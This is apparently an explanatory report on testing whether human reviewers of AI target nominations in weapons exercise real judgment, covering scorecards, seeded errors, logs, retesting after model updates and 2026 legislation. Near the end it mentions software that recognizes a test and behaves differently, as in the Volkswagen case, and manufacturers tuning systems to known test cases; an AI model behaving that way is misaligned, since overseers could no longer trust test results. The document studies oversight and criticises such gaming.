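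The results should fit on one page, with a minimum for every part of the approval. All figures below, including the minimums, are illustrative.

| Part | Measure | Minimum | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must judge | Critical judgments that have matched test cases | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Understanding | Right answers on the weakest critical topic | 90% | 96% | Pass |
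| Catching errors | Wrong nominations rejected, with at most 10% of right ones rejected | 80% | 92% | Pass |
| Refusing or waiting | Wrong nominations rejected while a superior urges approval | 80% | 90% | Pass |
| Display | Cases in which the reviewer can reach the contrary evidence from the screen | 95% | 100% | Pass |
| Load | Wrong nominations rejected in bursts and in the last hour | 80% | 90% | Pass |
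| Time | Interventions that take effect within the decision window | 95% | 65% | Fail |

A third of the interventions come too late, but this system would pass if a programme office compared only the averages, because the seven results average 90% and the seven minimums average 89%. Exceeding the minimum on one measure can't make up for missing it on another. If the station were on the loop, a wrong attack would stop only if the reviewer recognized the error and acted in time. Assuming that the 92% was measured without a deadline and that slow cases are no harder than quick ones, the chance of both is $0.92 \times 0.65$, or about 60%, so four wrong attacks in ten would go ahead. An in-the-loop station would block them but also lose a third of its legitimate targets, and commanders would soon tell reviewers to hurry.

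A result should pass only if the evidence shows that the true rate is above the minimum, here 80%. Suppose the 92% comes from 55 catches in 60 independent seeded errors. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 83%, so the result passes. With 50 catches, the observed rate would still be above the minimum, at 83%, but the tester could be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least about 73%. That result should be recorded as "not shown", which should keep the system out of service just as a fail does. Otherwise a programme office could improve its chances of getting the system approved by running a smaller test.

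A system that fails one line of the test can sometimes still be used within narrower limits. By the earlier calculation, a window of 143 seconds would reduce late decisions to 5%. If a new trial confirmed that figure, the commander might use this station only for targets that allow at least that long. The pass would apply to that use, with the same software, screen, training and staffing, and at no more than 40 nominations an hour.

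Testers can advise on the minimums, but someone accountable for the attacks has to set them. That person has to do so before the simulator trials, because anyone who has seen the results will be tempted to decide that the score achieved, say 65%, is enough. Attacks in a village will need different minimums from defense against incoming missiles.

### Logs and past approvals

Reviewers' habits can change once a station is in service, so the unit needs a log complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct any decision. The log should record the times and evidence that an investigator of wartime strikes would need, as well as the software version, what the screen displayed at each moment, any messages from superiors, and when the decision took effect.

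Testers can check the log before the system enters service. They give the log of one simulated shift to an officer who wasn't there, ask for an account of a single approval, and compare that account with a video of the room. If the officer can't tell from the log whether the reviewer saw the uncropped footage, an investigator won't be able to tell after a real strike either.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail to review an engagement afterward. The operators' actions matter most here, because a record of why the software chose a truck can't show whether the reviewer considered those reasons.

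The unit should also re-examine a random sample of past approvals. To limit hindsight bias, a second reviewer first decides each case afresh from the evidence available at the time, without seeing the original decision or the outcome. The second reviewer then compares the case with what people later found on the ground, if anyone was able to look. If 1% of approvals were wrong, the unit would have to sample 299 approvals for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 75 hours. The sample should also include some rejections, or reviewers will learn that only approvals can get them into trouble.

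### Seeded cases and the airport precedent

Airports already test screeners during real work by planting fake threats. In Threat Image Projection, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the machine then shows whether it planted one. If the screener misses the planted image, a message appears soon afterwards. This gives screeners practice and feedback on a rare event and provides their employer with a record of misses.

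In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether such records could be used to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling enough data for each person and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners must find. A small library would test whether screeners remember the pictures. False alarms are harder to score because a screener who flags a bag without a planted image may have seen something real.

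Good scores on planted images don't prove that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body searches, which planted images can't measure. A force that plants test cases should likewise keep running full exercises.

The airport method is safe because a screener who misses a projected gun lets through a bag that contains no gun. But a reviewer who misses a seeded nomination approves an attack on something the tester knows is a wrong target, and only software then prevents the attack.

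Suppose 100 stations work three shifts a day and each shift includes one seeded nomination, for a total of 109,500 a year. If reviewers approve 20% of them, the software has to block 21,900 approvals. If it fails to block one in 10,000, about two of the approved attacks will go ahead each year.

Planted cases carry other dangers even if the block never fails. A planted case can take up time while a real nomination lapses. Another headquarters may copy the false target into its own database. Reviewers who know about the practice may approve a real attack because they think it's a drill. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defense command, which displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

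A safer substitute is a replay station with the same screen and no connection to any weapon. Reviewers go there at random times during a shift, including near the end, and judge recorded nominations, some with errors added. They must always know they are at the replay station so that they never have to guess whether an approval is real, even though this makes the test less of a surprise. If 20 reviewers each judge 20 replayed nominations a week and one in twenty contains an added error, the unit collects 60 judgments of nominations with errors in three weeks.

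In quiet periods, supervisors can also ask an occasional live question about a real nomination, which puts no false target into the system.

### Retesting after updates

An update can make reviewers worse at catching errors even if it improves the software. If a new model no longer swaps trucks, the remaining errors will be rarer and may be of a kind that nobody has practiced finding. The tester has to look for the new model's errors before writing new cases, because rerunning only the old cases would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that the software no longer makes.

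If the screen changes, testers should compare it with the old one and measure understanding again. If nominations per hour increase, they should recheck load and time, and if the radio or weapon is new, they should retest the abort. For small updates, six reviewers could each judge ten seeded errors in a day. This would be enough to detect a large drop in performance but not to renew the whole scorecard. If the results fall, the unit should return to the previous version or stop using the station until a fuller trial is done.

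Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, have proposed a slower cycle. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make each official verification of a system valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". Software updated monthly would go through 36 versions in that time. The bill separately requires appropriate testing of changes made after the first operational trials, as directed by the Pentagon's chief operational tester. How often systems are retested would depend largely on whether that official considers a new model worth testing when the station around it looks the same.

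### What official bodies require

In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office treats the fit between people and systems as one of four areas of AI testing, alongside the model, the integrated system and operational trials. Such guidance helps testers decide what to examine, but each program still needs its own minimums.

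The British Ministry of Defence has a human-factors standard for equipment, Defence Standard 00-251, and in 2024 it published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. Since 2022, the ministry's policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervision during the attack or limits that people set beforehand, so a British tester has to know which a program relies on. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI that include testing throughout a system's life, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. These principles are a sensible outline for a test, but they don't set a limit on missed errors.

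The US Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the draft would require that people can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, that they receive adequate monitoring data, and that the system records its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

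The committee's text largely follows the bill by Coons and Reed, which repeats the directive's demand that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. The bill defines two "levels of human judgment" by how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. These levels classify the weapon but don't specify what the person has to do. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee's draft would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That ban therefore depends on a term that still has no measure.

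The Coons–Reed bill also exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to stop urgent or massed attacks. On a plain reading, its testing rules would therefore not cover Patriot, the source of some of the best-documented failures of human supervision. Another exemption may preserve the directive's gap for software that only nominates targets. The House version would go further on such software. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

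U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would let operators report unreliable weapons and poor interfaces, which testers can easily miss, without fear of reprisal. The committee adopted substantial parts of the bill, but the Arms Control Association's summary does not mention this reporting channel. It does mention a separate provision to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills.

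None of this is law. The House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to open debate failed, 50 to 46. The dispute was apparently about other matters, since the Democratic leader cited the military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that by 17 November the Senate had still not taken up the bill and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and work will start over in a Congress with Democratic majorities, where Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

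The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, yet that office would have to do much of the testing that the Senate draft demands. At the imaginary station, checking reviewers once with 60 seeded errors takes six shifts, and testing an abort or repeating the work for an update would take more time. A smaller staff will therefore probably mean fewer or weaker tests.

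### Doubts about the test itself

Critics can reasonably doubt that people decide in a simulator as they would in war, because no lives are at stake. This could distort the results in either direction, since fear may sharpen one reviewer's attention and narrow another's. Some wartime mistakes do recur in laboratories, as the Vincennes crew's did in the TADMUS trials. Failure in the simulator is therefore a good reason to hold a system back, while a system that passes should go on to a harder trial in the field. Once the system is in service, testers can validate the simulator by checking whether the crews that did best in it also have the fewest errors in the re-examined approvals.

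Crews also behave better when someone is watching. Long trials help, because few people can keep up the extra effort for five hours, but comparing logs from the trial with logs from service is a better check. If reviewers averaged 31 seconds per nomination in the trial but average 12 on similar cases in service, the scorecard no longer describes how they work.

People will also try to beat the test. A manufacturer can tune the software to known cases, a commander can send the best crew, and a programme office can leave lapsed nominations out of the count. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran, which measurements on ordinary roads helped to expose. For a review station, an independent office should keep the cases secret, choose the crews at random, retire cases after use, and compare the trial results with those from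 normal service.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because the cases have to stay classified. A list of the errors that reviewers miss would be very useful to an enemy. The force could still publish its methods, its minimums, the number of cases and the verdict on each line, and let cleared inspectors and legislators examine the rest. But the public would have to trust those inspectors. The Pentagon's decision to withhold its report on Minab suggests that outsiders may learn little when the result is embarrassing.

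### Certifying the weapon instead

Other critics think the reviewer is the wrong person to focus on. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that designers and commanders also exercise judgment, and that operators may have the least control. It also warns that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against a capable enemy.

Mary Cummings, who studied automation bias, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She argues that people make too many mistakes when they are under time pressure and given too much information, so the most meaningful decision is the earlier one about which targets to attack and under what conditions.

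One of her examples is from northern Iraq in 1994, when American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

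Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. Engineers must then prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can find and engage such a target better than a human could in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, while weapons that relied on machine learning to recognize moving targets fell far short of it. She would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces, and end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

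She is right that an abort button in the last seconds is a poor safeguard if nobody can use it well. But her other example shows why certifying the weapon can't replace testing the people. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had used faulty maps, and the reviewers missed the error. The Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab also seems to have been a precise weapon sent to a place that someone had wrongly approved.

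In both cases the failure came in Cummings's first layer. Her scheme gives officials at that layer more responsibility, so it becomes more important to test whether they exercise judgment. Testers can use the same scorecard for them, with a window of days and seeded errors in the maps and reports. Cummings also acknowledges that engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail. Her assessment dates from 2019, so testers should measure what current software can do.

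### When the machine does better

Cummings argues that if a machine proves better than people at identifying moving targets, armed forces would have an obligation to use it. The bill by Coons and Reed would move toward this position by exempting a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense finds it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous supervision, and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days.

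A machine can easily outperform a tired reviewer who has only a cropped picture and 20 seconds to decide. The supervised system should therefore pass the scorecard before anyone uses it as the standard for comparison.

A reviewer who catches fewer errors than the machine may still be worth keeping. Suppose the machine's automatic check catches 90% of the wrong nominations and a reviewer catches 80%. If their misses are independent, together they catch $1-0.1\times0.2$, or 98%. But if both rely on the same outdated image, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the reviewer may add almost nothing. Reviewers can also make results worse by overruling the machine when it is right, as Douer and Meyer's weaker students did. The tester should therefore measure how many of the machine's misses the reviewer catches and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer overrules.

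If the reviewer does not improve decisions and no redesign helps, the commander should stop presenting the reviewer's approval as a safeguard. The system then has to meet the legal and safety requirements for a weapon that attacks without human judgment. That may be possible for a gun that defends a ship from missiles but impossible for a drone over a village.

Some critics would still object to a system with a perfect score. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. His objection is about who decides, so better accuracy doesn't answer it. But people who share his view still have a reason to want the test, because a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes has let the software decide. Critics can fairly worry that governments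 will cite a passing score as moral permission. A government that published the scorecard would still have to argue separately that the killing was justified.
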